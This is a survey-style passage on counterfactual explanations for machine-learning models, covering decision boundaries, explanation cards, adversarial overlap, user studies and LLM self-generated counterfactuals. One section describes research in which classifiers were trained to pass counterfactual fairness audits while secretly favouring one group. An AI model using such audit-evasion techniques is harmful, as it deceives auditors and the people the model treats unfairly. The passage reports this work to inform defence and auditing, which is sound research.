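"Work five more hours" is a correct counterfactual explanation for an applicant who works 30 hours, but if they worked ten more, the model would still reject them. The same advice fails for an applicant who works 34 hours, because the model rejects people who work 39. The decision boundary consists of three thresholds, at 35, 38 and 48 hours, and the explanation reveals only the one at 35.

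Günther and colleagues show the same behaviour in a forest of 20 trees trained to predict income from survey data on Californians. Increasing the hours beyond the counterfactual brought back the low-income prediction, and so did small changes to the counterfactual. The advice also failed for someone who started with slightly longer hours. A single decision tree trained on the same data had a much simpler boundary and none of these failures. The comparison covers only one person and one counterfactual, so it shows that the failures can happen but not how often.

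Readers may also infer that the named feature matters in general. That is true in the linear loan model, where raising b by one unit always adds 4 points. In the three-tree forest, however, an extra hour makes no difference to someone who works 40. The advice to work 35 hours has only what Amgoud and Cooper call Weak Validity. A stronger condition, Sceptical Validity, requires every other value of the feature to change the decision, and 40 hours does not change it.

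Even with a linear model, a plan based on a counterfactual can fail, because features often change together in the world. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, discuss a lender that considers income and length of employment. Let a be income and b be length of employment in the loan model. According to one correct explanation, the applicant at (2, 3) should raise her income to 4.33. If she does so by changing jobs, b drops to 0 and her score falls from −7 to −12. If she stays in her job and gets a raise when b reaches 4, an income of 3 is enough.

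### Giving a range instead of a point

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose an explanation card, on which the provider lists the conclusions that hold for its particular model. One of their cards comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Other loans and housing make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The same advice works for applicants younger than 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

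Another card advises someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The advice also holds for longer hours, but a reader who assumed that a doctorate would be at least as good as a master's could be wrong.

These ranges are easy to compute for a decision tree. Every split compares one feature with a threshold, so each leaf covers a box of inputs that all get the same label. The box around the counterfactual gives the range in which the advice succeeds. To find the people who can use the same advice, Günther and colleagues shift that box back by the recommended change and keep the part that overlaps the applicant's box. In the working-hours example, the approved range runs from 35 hours to just under 38. Shifting it back by five gives 30 to just under 33, so "work five more hours" is good advice for anyone in that range. For a larger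 forest, a provider could take the overlap of one leaf from every tree, but with many trees the overlap may be tiny.

A mathematical argument also supports giving ranges. It uses a definition from *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model might be. The paper measures complexity by how well functions in the set can fit random labels on a random sample of inputs.

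If the reader knows only that the model's score is a continuous function, a single counterfactual is uninformative, because a continuous function can pass through that point and take any values on a finite sample of other inputs. Knowing that the advice is also monotone in one feature doesn't help, since this fixes the label only along a line, which a random sample will almost surely miss. The cards paper proves that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a box, around either itself or the original input, in which the label is fixed. A box has volume, so some sample points can fall inside it, where the fixed label restricts the function's values.

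This result applies to a reader who can rule out almost nothing about the model, so it doesn't prove that single counterfactuals are worthless. The conclusion would change completely if the reader knew that the boundary was straight. An informative explanation can also be useless in practice if the box is too narrow for anyone to target, which is why the cards give its size. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people draw the inferences the paper describes or whether cards prevent mistakes, though they cite a 2024 user study in which people found ranges easier to understand.

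Several diverse counterfactuals, such as those from DiCE, also reveal more of the boundary than one does, but they can mislead. An applicant who learns that both 35 and 48 hours would succeed will probably conclude that 40 would too, though it may not. Giving a range of hours that would all succeed avoids this mistake. Either way, the lender discloses more than it would with one counterfactual, and Barocas and colleagues warn that enough explanations will reveal the whole model, which gives firms a reason to resist providing them.

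### Counterfactuals with no data behind them

The approved range between 35 and 38 hours might contain no one from the training data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example with the same label without crossing the model's boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that is an artifact of the model. A companion discussion, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), attributes such faults to overfitting and to excessive generalisation into regions without data.

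Laugel and colleagues measured how common the pockets are by sampling points around each test example, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They then checked which points with that other label could be linked to training data by a chain of small steps. With random forests of 200 trees, between 37 and 81 per cent of test examples had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset, with the highest figure for data on criminal reoffending. For house prices, the figure was 63 per cent with random forests and 29 per cent with a support vector classifier, whose boundaries are smoother. Logistic regression cannot have such pockets because its boundary is linear.

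Laugel and colleagues also ran three existing search methods on the examples most at risk, those where more than a quarter of the nearby candidates were unjustified. On a small dataset of iris flowers, as few as 63 per cent of the counterfactuals were justified. On the reoffending data, 94 to 98 per cent were. So the pockets are common, but the searches ended in them less often than the number of pockets would suggest. Laugel and colleagues think that methods which move farther from the original input are more likely to avoid them.

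The usual reply is to add a plausibility constraint, but this needs some access to the training data, which a black-box method doesn't have. Whether a pocket should be excluded also depends on who will use the explanation. A physician would have little use for a diagnostic explanation that no actual case supports, but a developer would want to know about the pocket because the model does behave that way there.

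### The same points as an attack

DeepFool, a well-known method for making adversarial examples, takes the shortest step that changes a model's output. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + c, that step is

δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w.

In the loan example, f(x) = −7, w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖² = 25, so δ = (0.84, 1.12). The attack produces (2.84, 4.12), the same point that served as a counterfactual explanation.

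Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) show in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* that, for linear models and suitable settings, Wachter's search gives the same answer as two standard attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. For other models, they use a linear approximation near the input to derive an upper limit on how far apart the answers can be. This limit shrinks as the input gets closer to the boundary.

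They also compared the methods on income, bail and credit data. For the income and bail data, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The rankings from a counterfactual method and an attack had an average correlation between 0.90 and 1.00 when both followed gradients or both searched with a generator of realistic inputs. Several pairs that mixed the two approaches scored below 0.7. The generator result means that a plausibility constraint does not by itself separate explanations from attacks, since attackers can use the same constraint to make their examples look natural.

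Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. Freiesleben argues against equating counterfactuals with adversarial examples. A classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 altered until it really is a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples, because those must be misclassified. The overlap between the two therefore depends on the model's errors as well as on how the counterfactual search is done.

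This also helps explain why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images but sensible advice for tabular data. Training images cover a tiny fraction of possible images, so the nearest input with another label probably lies where the model is extrapolating. Tabular data has fewer features and simpler relations between them, and a distance that favours few changes often leaves those relations intact. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead used straight-line distance and let every feature change. With summed absolute distance, the loan search returns (2, 4.75), a point DeepFool would not return.

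Still, neither kind of search uses the true label, so the output alone cannot show whether a counterfactual is also an adversarial example. Anyone can label a handwritten digit by looking at it, but the true label for an invented loan applicant is whether that person would have repaid, which nobody can check.

### Models built to mislead

An auditor might use counterfactuals to test a lender's model for discrimination. If rejected women need much larger changes than rejected men to get a loan, the model treats the two groups unequally. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks that pass this test while favouring one group.

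The trick works because the search for a counterfactual moves step by step from the applicant's data and can stop in a local minimum. Slack and colleagues trained the network so that searches from the real data found counterfactuals at similar distances for both groups, but a search from a slightly altered copy of a favoured applicant's data found a much closer one. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year before the search led to advice that was far easier to follow.

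The effect was largest when Wachter's search was applied to a model that predicts violent crime in American communities. The average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would see almost no difference. With the small alteration, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. For the other search methods and for a credit dataset, the alteration reduced the distance by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.5. The manipulation lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. A plausibility check would probably not have caught it either, since the manipulated models' counterfactuals were about as realistic as those of an ordinary model.

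Slack and colleagues tried three defences on the crime data. Starting the search from a randomly altered copy of the input cut the advantage to 1.2 times, though the network trained against that search was only 75 per cent accurate. Limiting the search to fewer features eliminated the counterfactuals that required only small changes, with little effect on accuracy. Smaller networks were harder to manipulate, but their accuracy fell from 80 to 72 per cent.

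All these attacks assume that the model's owner knows which search the auditor will use, which is plausible if regulators publish their tests. They work because the auditor measures the distance to whatever counterfactual the search finds, which may be much farther away than the closest one. Slack and colleagues therefore call for methods that are guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual, and for counterfactuals that do not change drastically when the input changes slightly.

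### Searching for an answer that survives mistakes

Robust search looks for the nearest input that keeps the new label even if the person misses the target by up to a chosen amount. In the working-hours example, if the applicant might miss by up to an hour either way, the robust answer is 36 hours instead of 35, because everything from 35 to 37 is approved. If the applicant might miss by two hours, no target between 35 and 38 is safe, and the answer is 50. That advice is more reliable, but the applicant has to work 20 extra hours instead of five.

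The method of Liao and colleagues does this for conditional Gaussian network classifiers, which describe each class by bell-shaped distributions and a graph of how the features depend on one another. There are infinitely many possible deviations to check, so the search alternates between two problems, finding the nearest counterfactual and finding the deviation that would do most to undo it. It adds that deviation to a list, then looks for the nearest counterfactual that remains valid under every deviation on the list. It stops when even the worst deviation breaks the requirement by no more than a tiny tolerance. Liao and colleagues prove that this takes a finite number of rounds if each problem can be solved exactly.

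They solved the problems with a direct version that works on the original equations and an approximate version that replaces the curved terms with straight-line approximations. On banknote data with four features and diabetes data with eight, the direct version took less than a tenth of a second on average and usually needed two rounds. The approximate version averaged more than 14 minutes on the most densely connected diabetes model. On radar data with 32 features, the approximate version was infeasible, and one or two of every 25 direct runs on models with connected features took over an hour. The answers were almost fully robust, remaining valid under deviations of at least 98 per cent of the required size on average.

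The deviations were at most about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the experiments show protection against small slips but don't test major changes in someone's life. The work also doesn't fully provide the guarantee that Slack and colleagues wanted, because the proof that the rounds will end doesn't cover the approximation, and the direct version can stop at a local optimum. Liao and colleagues add that when the two classes are far apart, a robust counterfactual may lie in a region with hardly any data, so it could still describe an implausible person.

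### What one counterfactual proves

If two inputs get different outputs, the model is sensitive to the difference between them, whatever the rest of the boundary looks like. If the inputs differ only in race, then race affected the decision in that case. If they differ in several features, the pair shows only that the combined change matters. Freiesleben describes a search that returns a point slightly farther away than the closest one, with an added change of gender that had no effect on the output. An applicant shown this point would think that gender affected the decision. The closest counterfactual cannot contain such a useless change, because undoing it would give a closer one. If the search doesn't guarantee the closest counterfactual, a developer can test each changed feature by undoing it, much as DiCE does.

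A counterfactual cannot prove that the model ignores the features the counterfactual leaves unchanged. In the loan example, the explanation (2, 4.75) changes only b, although each unit of a is worth 3 points. Contrast sets can likewise expose a fault but cannot rule out others. Barocas and colleagues point out that short explanations give power to whoever chooses which features to mention. A lender whose model penalised applicants for their race could send each of them a correct explanation that mentioned only savings. Ruling out such a penalty requires varying race across the full range of other features, or a model simple enough that its structure shows whether it uses race.

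## Do counterfactual explanations help people understand a model?

Experiments with human readers measure three outcomes, often all called "understanding": whether people find an explanation satisfying and trust the decision-maker more, whether they can predict the model's other decisions, and whether they notice when it uses a factor it shouldn't. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. For example, a rejected applicant who is told that a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan may be satisfied and trust the bank more, yet have no idea what the model would decide about her friend and not notice that it penalises people for their postcode.

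Researchers call the second outcome simulatability, meaning how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with two tests. In the forward test, people study explanations of some outputs and then predict the model's output for other inputs. In the counterfactual test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

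User tests are scarce compared with the number of methods. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which only 21 per cent included any user testing.

### Predicting the model's output

An explanation can easily look useful in a prediction test without helping people understand the model. The explanation may contain the answer. People may score well by giving the true label every time, because the model is usually right. They may also improve just because they have seen more examples.

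Hase and Bansal guarded against all of this. Their forward test used inputs that they had not explained. They chose equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, and half of the edits in the counterfactual test left the output unchanged. Each person made the same predictions twice, first without explanations and then with them, so that any change in accuracy was due to the explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models were two neural networks, one that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and one that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

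One of the five kinds of explanation tested was a counterfactual with a path leading to it, which listed the edits one at a time until the output changed, along with the model's score at each step. This explanation lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on film reviews and raised it by 5.3 points on incomes. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about 13 and 10 points to either side, so there was no clear benefit, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input and lists the weight of each feature, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points, a statistically significant gain. None of the five methods clearly helped on film reviews.

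One of the test items suggests why. The model gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The counterfactual explanation replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique", which made the output negative. Readers then had to predict the output for a version with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" in place of "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". The explanation shows that three changes together cross the boundary, but not whether "sappy" mattered or whether "teary" would act like it. The correct answer was negative, and across all the methods only 7 of 13 responses were right.

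Warren and colleagues found a clearer but small benefit. They asked 127 people to predict the output of SafeLimit, an app that supposedly judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In the first phase, participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation (for example, John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4). A second group read a causal explanation (he was over the limit because he drank 4 units), and a control group read only that he was over the limit. In the second phase, everyone judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

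Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 per cent of the time and the control group 59.0 per cent, a difference of about two correct answers in every 40. The causal group scored 61.4 per cent, which was not significantly different from either of the others. In this experiment, a counterfactual was therefore better than no explanation, but Warren and colleagues could not show that it was better than naming the decisive feature.

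The app was also unusually easy to explain. It used a standard blood alcohol formula with five inputs, and most adults already know that another drink raises blood alcohol. Participants could safely assume that once a change in a feature had flipped the app's answer, a larger change in the same direction would not flip it back. That assumption fails for many random forests. Each question also told participants which feature to consider. Because the experiment treated the app's answers as correct, learning about the app was the same as learning about alcohol. The result therefore cannot show whether counterfactuals help people predict a model's answers when they are wrong, which Hase and Bansal's balanced design could test.

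Between the first and second phases, participants improved on questions about categorical features (sex and whether the drinker had a full stomach) but not on questions about numerical ones (weight, number of drinks and hours of drinking). The pattern was much the same in all three groups, so counterfactuals did not remove the difficulty with numbers. Yet the usual methods of searching for counterfactuals treat categorical and numerical changes alike.

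By far the largest benefits come from a game in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). Players look after a pack of 20 aliens and choose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed them. A decision tree sets the pack's growth rate based on each meal, and the pack grows or shrinks accordingly. In the first experiment, growth increased with the number of leaves of one plant, up to five, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of a second plant and at least four of a third. Players chose 12 meals. After every second meal, they saw a summary of the last two, and half of the players also saw, for each meal, a counterfactual that would have led to a higher growth rate.

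Kuhl and colleagues analysed data from 39 players. Those who received counterfactuals built up their packs, while none of the control players had grown theirs beyond the minimum of two aliens by the last round. In a second experiment, with 43 players and a rule that involved only two plants, some control players improved, but the counterfactual group was significantly ahead from the fifth round on.

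Much of this gain may not reflect understanding. The counterfactual is a better meal, so a player can serve it in the next round without knowing why it works. The control group received no such hint, so the two groups had different amounts of information. A survey after the game is better evidence of understanding, because players had to say which plants mattered. In the first experiment, players who had seen counterfactuals identified the relevant plants more accurately, averaging 3.0 matches against 1.9 for the control group. In the second, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, which did not differ significantly, although everyone in the counterfactual group named the plant that drove growth, compared with only 57 per cent of the control group.

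The same team used the game to test whether counterfactuals need to be plausible, as is usually required. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones that had to resemble the training data. But the game removes one reason for wanting plausible counterfactuals, because players have no expectations about what aliens eat. A loan applicant, by contrast, would reject an absurd suggestion.

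Because recruiting readers is slow and expensive, some researchers now use a language model to make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanation. A simulator that works out the answer from the input alone would score well whether the explanation was good or bad. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human readers and language models, so the two can at least be compared.

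### A range or a single point?

The mathematical case for giving a range of successful values is that it rules out more of what the model might do. Whether readers benefit is a separate matter, and Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested it on 236 people recruited online. Each person was in one of four groups. The control group received no explanations, and the second group received SHAP scores for the importance of each feature. The third received single counterfactuals, which gave the closest changes that would lower the predicted price of a house by €50,000. The fourth received ranges, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. (The abstract calls this a within-subjects design, but all the comparisons are between groups.)

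The model was a random forest that predicted house prices from ten features, such as living area, garden size and year of construction. It was trained on artificial data based on the Dutch housing market and explained 77 per cent of the variation in price on test data. Predicting house prices is closer to a real application than tasks involving a blood-alcohol formula or an alien's diet. Participants didn't need to know anything about Dutch houses, but the researchers asked whether they had recently bought or considered buying a home.

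Everyone went through three blocks of tasks:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the AI's price and their group's explanation. They estimated the true price and then learned what it was.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features. They estimated both the true price and the price the AI would predict, and then saw both answers and the explanation.
3. For 30 houses, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves. Each error lowered their score, and a higher score improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. In half of these trials, three of the ten features were hidden.

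The table compares each group with the control group. The first row gives differences in error size, in standard deviations of a transformed error measure, after Röber and colleagues adjusted for gender, education and age. A negative number means smaller errors. The fourth row gives the change in the log-odds of choosing the AI before adjustment, and the effect remained after adjustment.

| Task | Importance scores | Single counterfactual | Range |
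|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the true price with the AI's price in view | −0.097 (p = 0.163) | −0.123 (p = 0.079) | −0.164 (p < 0.05) |
| Estimate the true price without it | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Predict the AI's price | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Choose the AI, all features visible | no significant difference | no significant difference | +3.989 (p < 0.01) |
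| Choose the AI, three features hidden | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Ranges therefore did better than giving no explanation on two measures. This is weak evidence for Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are superior to the other explanations. They found no significant differences between the types of explanation, and in the first row the estimate for ranges is only slightly better than the one for single counterfactuals. One result can be just above the threshold for significance and another just below it without any reliable difference between the two.

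The first row also probably doesn't measure understanding of the model. Participants could see the AI's price, which tended to be more accurate than their own estimate, so anyone who simply moved their estimate towards it would have done better. The third row tests understanding directly, because participants had to predict the AI's price themselves, and none of the explanations improved their predictions. Control participants also had plenty of examples to learn from, since they had by then seen the AI's price for 20 houses and saw it again after every question in the second block.

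Taken literally, the coefficient of 3.989 for reliance multiplies the odds of choosing the AI by about 54 for a participant with a given initial tendency to choose it. The difference in the share of trials is much smaller than this suggests, because someone who already chooses the AI almost every time has little room to change. The effect disappeared when three features were hidden, and all the groups then chose the AI in more than half of the trials.

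More reliance was good here because the AI usually made smaller errors. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they can't say whether ranges would also lead people to follow a bad model. An experiment described by Warren and colleagues gives some reason for concern. People who received explanations from a simulated app for insulin doses tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. They believed they understood the system better than the control group did, but they were no better at predicting it.

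In an unplanned finding from the housing experiment, men made larger errors than women and relied less on the AI, and none of the background variables accounted for this. The ranges were also narrower in scope than the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose. A card specifies which other people can use the same advice, and a reader may need that information to predict the model's output for somebody else.

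### What people prefer, and what the metrics measure

Search methods minimise distance or the number of changes partly on the assumption that people want such explanations. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 crowd workers. Each worker imagined 20 rejected loan applications and chose between two changes that would get the loan approved. They chose the one nearer to the original application 63.81 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, and the one that changed fewer features about 69 per cent of the time.

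The pairs were not typical, however, because Choudhury and colleagues picked cases in which unweighted distance favoured one option and weighted distance favoured the other. The weights were their own guesses at how hard each feature is to change. Workers mostly chose the option that was nearer by unweighted distance, so the guessed weights predicted their choices worse than no weights at all. One worker, for instance, would rather move from the private sector to a government job than borrow less money.

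People differ in what they find difficult, so a second study gave each person their own weights. The distance is then

d(x, x′) = Σₖ wₖ · |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ,

where wₖ is large if this person finds feature k hard to change. These weights can change which option is nearest, just as dividing by the MAD did in the loan example, but they come from the person instead of the data.

Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people twice. They estimated each person's weights from 25 choices made in the first interview. In the second, each person chose 15 times between the nearest option by unweighted distance and the nearest by distance using their own weights. People preferred the weighted option 80.2 per cent of the time. They also had limits beyond which they rejected a suggestion. One person would not consider any credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments.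 Whether the numbers were round made no difference.

Combining the limits with the weights predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but the researchers tested this rule on the same interviews they had drawn it from. The preference for personal weights is better supported, because the researchers collected the weights in one interview and tested them in another. This preference suggests that a lender should ask applicants what they can change before searching for advice, or offer several options as DiCE does. However, the choices concerned advice to act on for hypothetical loans, and none required understanding the model.

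Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested the usual metrics more broadly in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They generated counterfactuals for classifiers of poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and selected 85 of them. 167 people each rated 12 of these on qualities such as whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the ratings into one score per counterfactual and compared it with seven automatic metrics, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original and the distance from the training data.

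Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average score, at 0.31. The trust score measures how much closer a counterfactual is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value.

The averages hide larger correlations with opposite signs on individual datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics of size and distance correlated negatively with the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64, while for obesity most correlations were positive. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes to mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations of obesity. Their questionnaire used 1 for "definitely yes" and 4 for "definitely no", so this conclusion holds only if they reversed the scale before computing the correlations. Either way, the same metric can correlate positively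 with people's ratings on one dataset and negatively on another.

Combining several metrics did not reliably predict people's ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations of the metrics with five kinds of statistical model. On average, every kind predicted the ratings of new counterfactuals less well than guessing the mean rating. The best result they highlight used three metrics and accounted for a third of the variation in satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

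The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from this. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it could reliably detect only strong correlations (0.5 or more). Individual raters also agreed little with one another, which restricts how well any metric could match their average. But if people disagree that much about which explanations are good, a single number is unlikely to capture what they want.

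Metrics also shouldn't be judged only by how well they match people's ratings, because an explanation can be rated highly without helping people predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal asked readers to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A combination of several methods was among the highest-rated explanations but did not clearly help readers.

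The SafeLimit experiment shows a similar gap. People who received counterfactuals were more satisfied than those who received causal explanations (27.8 against 22.8 on a summed scale) and trusted the app more (26.2 against 20.2), but the two groups did not differ significantly in their predictions. The control group, which received no explanation, was about as satisfied as the counterfactual group. The causal explanations may have annoyed people by repeating a number they had already seen.

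Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people to rank explanations of a smart home's behaviour by preference. The rankings can't show whether counterfactuals improve understanding, because the sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, and the study didn't test what participants had learned.

### Noticing a spurious cue

A developer can look through a classifier's outputs for signs that it relies on the wrong thing, without any explanation. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether counterfactuals reveal more than this, using a classifier with planted biases.

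Sixt and colleagues used images of abstract animals made of eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards and a "Stretchy" has them moved outwards. Some animals had legs in between, and among these the Stretchies were more often red and the Peekies more often blue, so colour helped a model to guess the class. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class. Sixt and colleagues trained a neural network that was right 96.7 per cent of the time, then changed one attribute at a time to find out what the network had learned to use.

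The participants, all with academic degrees, watched short videos about the animals and the task. One group then saw a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by the network's confidence that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. A second group saw rows of counterfactual images, each row showing one animal changing gradually as the network's score moved from one class to the other. Everyone judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. After exclusions, the grid group had 71 people and the counterfactual group 62.

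| Attribute | How often changing it changed the output | Correct answer | Right answers with the grid | Right answers with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | about 3.5% | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% |

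Overall, the counterfactual group was right 84.5 per cent of the time and the grid group 80.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.441). A third group, which saw images with highlighted regions that supposedly represented the network's concepts, scored 32.2 per cent. That is worse than guessing, so an explanation can leave people more confused than no explanation would.

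Colour was the bias that people found hardest to spot in the grid, and counterfactuals raised the share who found it by 23 percentage points. The overall average doesn't show this result, which matters most for spurious cues. The participants' written answers help explain it, because many of those who missed the bias argued that colour could not be relevant when they could see both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies. A grid will always contain such exceptions when a cue is only partly reliable. In a counterfactual row the animal stays the same, so a steady shift from red to blue is easier to connect with the network's score.

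The same rows misled people about the background, because the method that produced them altered it very slightly. Of the people who noticed the alteration, 12 concluded that the background mattered. Freiesleben warned of this kind of useless change, and the experiment shows that it does mislead people. Their mistake was understandable, because changing the background did occasionally change the network's output, nearly as often as changing the shape of the blocks, but in no consistent direction. Sixt and colleagues corrected for making several single-attribute comparisons but had not planned them in advance, so the result for colour should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

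Noticing a bias may not lead people to act on it. In pilot studies for the same experiment, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. People might judge differently if they had something at stake or if the bias were plainly unfair. Kuhl and colleagues mention an experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which counterfactual explanations exposed biased classifiers more clearly than a list of relevant features did.

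The abstract animals also simplified the task. Participants only had to say which attributes the network used, whereas auditors of a real model must also decide which ones it should use. In photographs of skin, a change in the colour of a mole may be a medical sign, while a change in the lighting is not, and it takes a dermatologist to tell many such cases apart. Realistic images do not replace that judgement. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal scans, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated counterfactuals from real images, but an image can look real and still include a change that had no effect on the classifier.

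Alex DeGrave, Su-In Lee and their colleagues audited five AI systems for dermatology by generating counterfactual versions of skin images and having physicians describe in medical terms what had changed. *More than skin deep* (2024), an account from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, reports that the audit showed both where the classifiers used factors that dermatologists consider clinically significant and where they fell short. Unlike the experiment with abstract animals, the audit used real models and expert readers. To measure how much the generated images contributed, a second group of dermatologists would need to look for the same faults in ordinary photographs sorted by the classifier's output.

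## Can a language model say what would change its own answer?

Most of the counterfactuals discussed so far came from a search run outside the model. With a large language model, a user can instead ask the model itself which small edit would have changed its answer. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. For example, if a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, a doctor might ask what would have changed the prediction, and the model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. The reply may be false, but the doctor can check it by asking the model about the same patient with that blood pressure.

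### Validity and minimality

In the test, the model first answers a question about an input, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000 a year. The researcher then asks it to revise the input so that it would give the other answer. Finally, the researcher gives the model the revised input in a fresh session, where it cannot see its first answer or the request to change it.

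A revision is valid if the model gives the requested answer in the fresh session. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have done so. Checking validity takes one extra question, but checking minimality requires knowing where the model's boundary lies. In Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, the inputs were therefore invented cases with only two to four features, and each model answered for every possible case. The income task, for example, had 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 people. The researchers could then look up the nearest case with the other answer. They defined the excess distance as how much farther the model's revision was from the original than that nearest case was. With p features, the distance is

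d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ,

so it runs from 0 for identical cases to 1 for opposite extremes.

Suppose age is the only feature, ranging from 17 to 96, and the model answers "above $50,000" for everyone aged 30 or over. For a 26-year-old, the minimal revision that changes the answer is to age 30. A revision to 60 is also valid, but it overshoots by 30 years. Dividing this by the 79-year range gives an excess distance of 0.38. A revision to 28 is smaller but doesn't change the answer.

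A model could do well on either validity or excess distance without identifying the threshold. If it changed every age to 96, its revisions would be valid for all 13 ages below 30, with an excess distance of 0.84. If it always added one year, its revisions would be valid only for age 29, so its validity would be 8 per cent, but its excess distance would be zero because that score counts only valid revisions.

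### What happens when models try

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, on income, house prices and heart disease. In one prompt, they asked for any revision that would change the model's answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision, explained how to compute the distance, and told the model to go just across its own decision boundary. The table gives averages over the seven models.

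| Task | Any revision: validity | Any revision: excess distance | Smallest revision: validity | Smallest revision: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

The results closely resemble the two blind strategies. When o3 had to revise a house so that o3 itself would price it above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46 per cent of the time. When the prompt asked for the smallest revision, the models usually made changes too small to cross the boundary. They found the nearest case only 15 per cent of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

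The large distances under the first prompt are not exactly errors, because that prompt did not ask for a small change. But they make the explanations nearly useless, since anyone could guess that a model would predict a high price for a mansion. The low validity under the second prompt is more serious, because a doctor who trusted such an answer would usually be wrong about the model.

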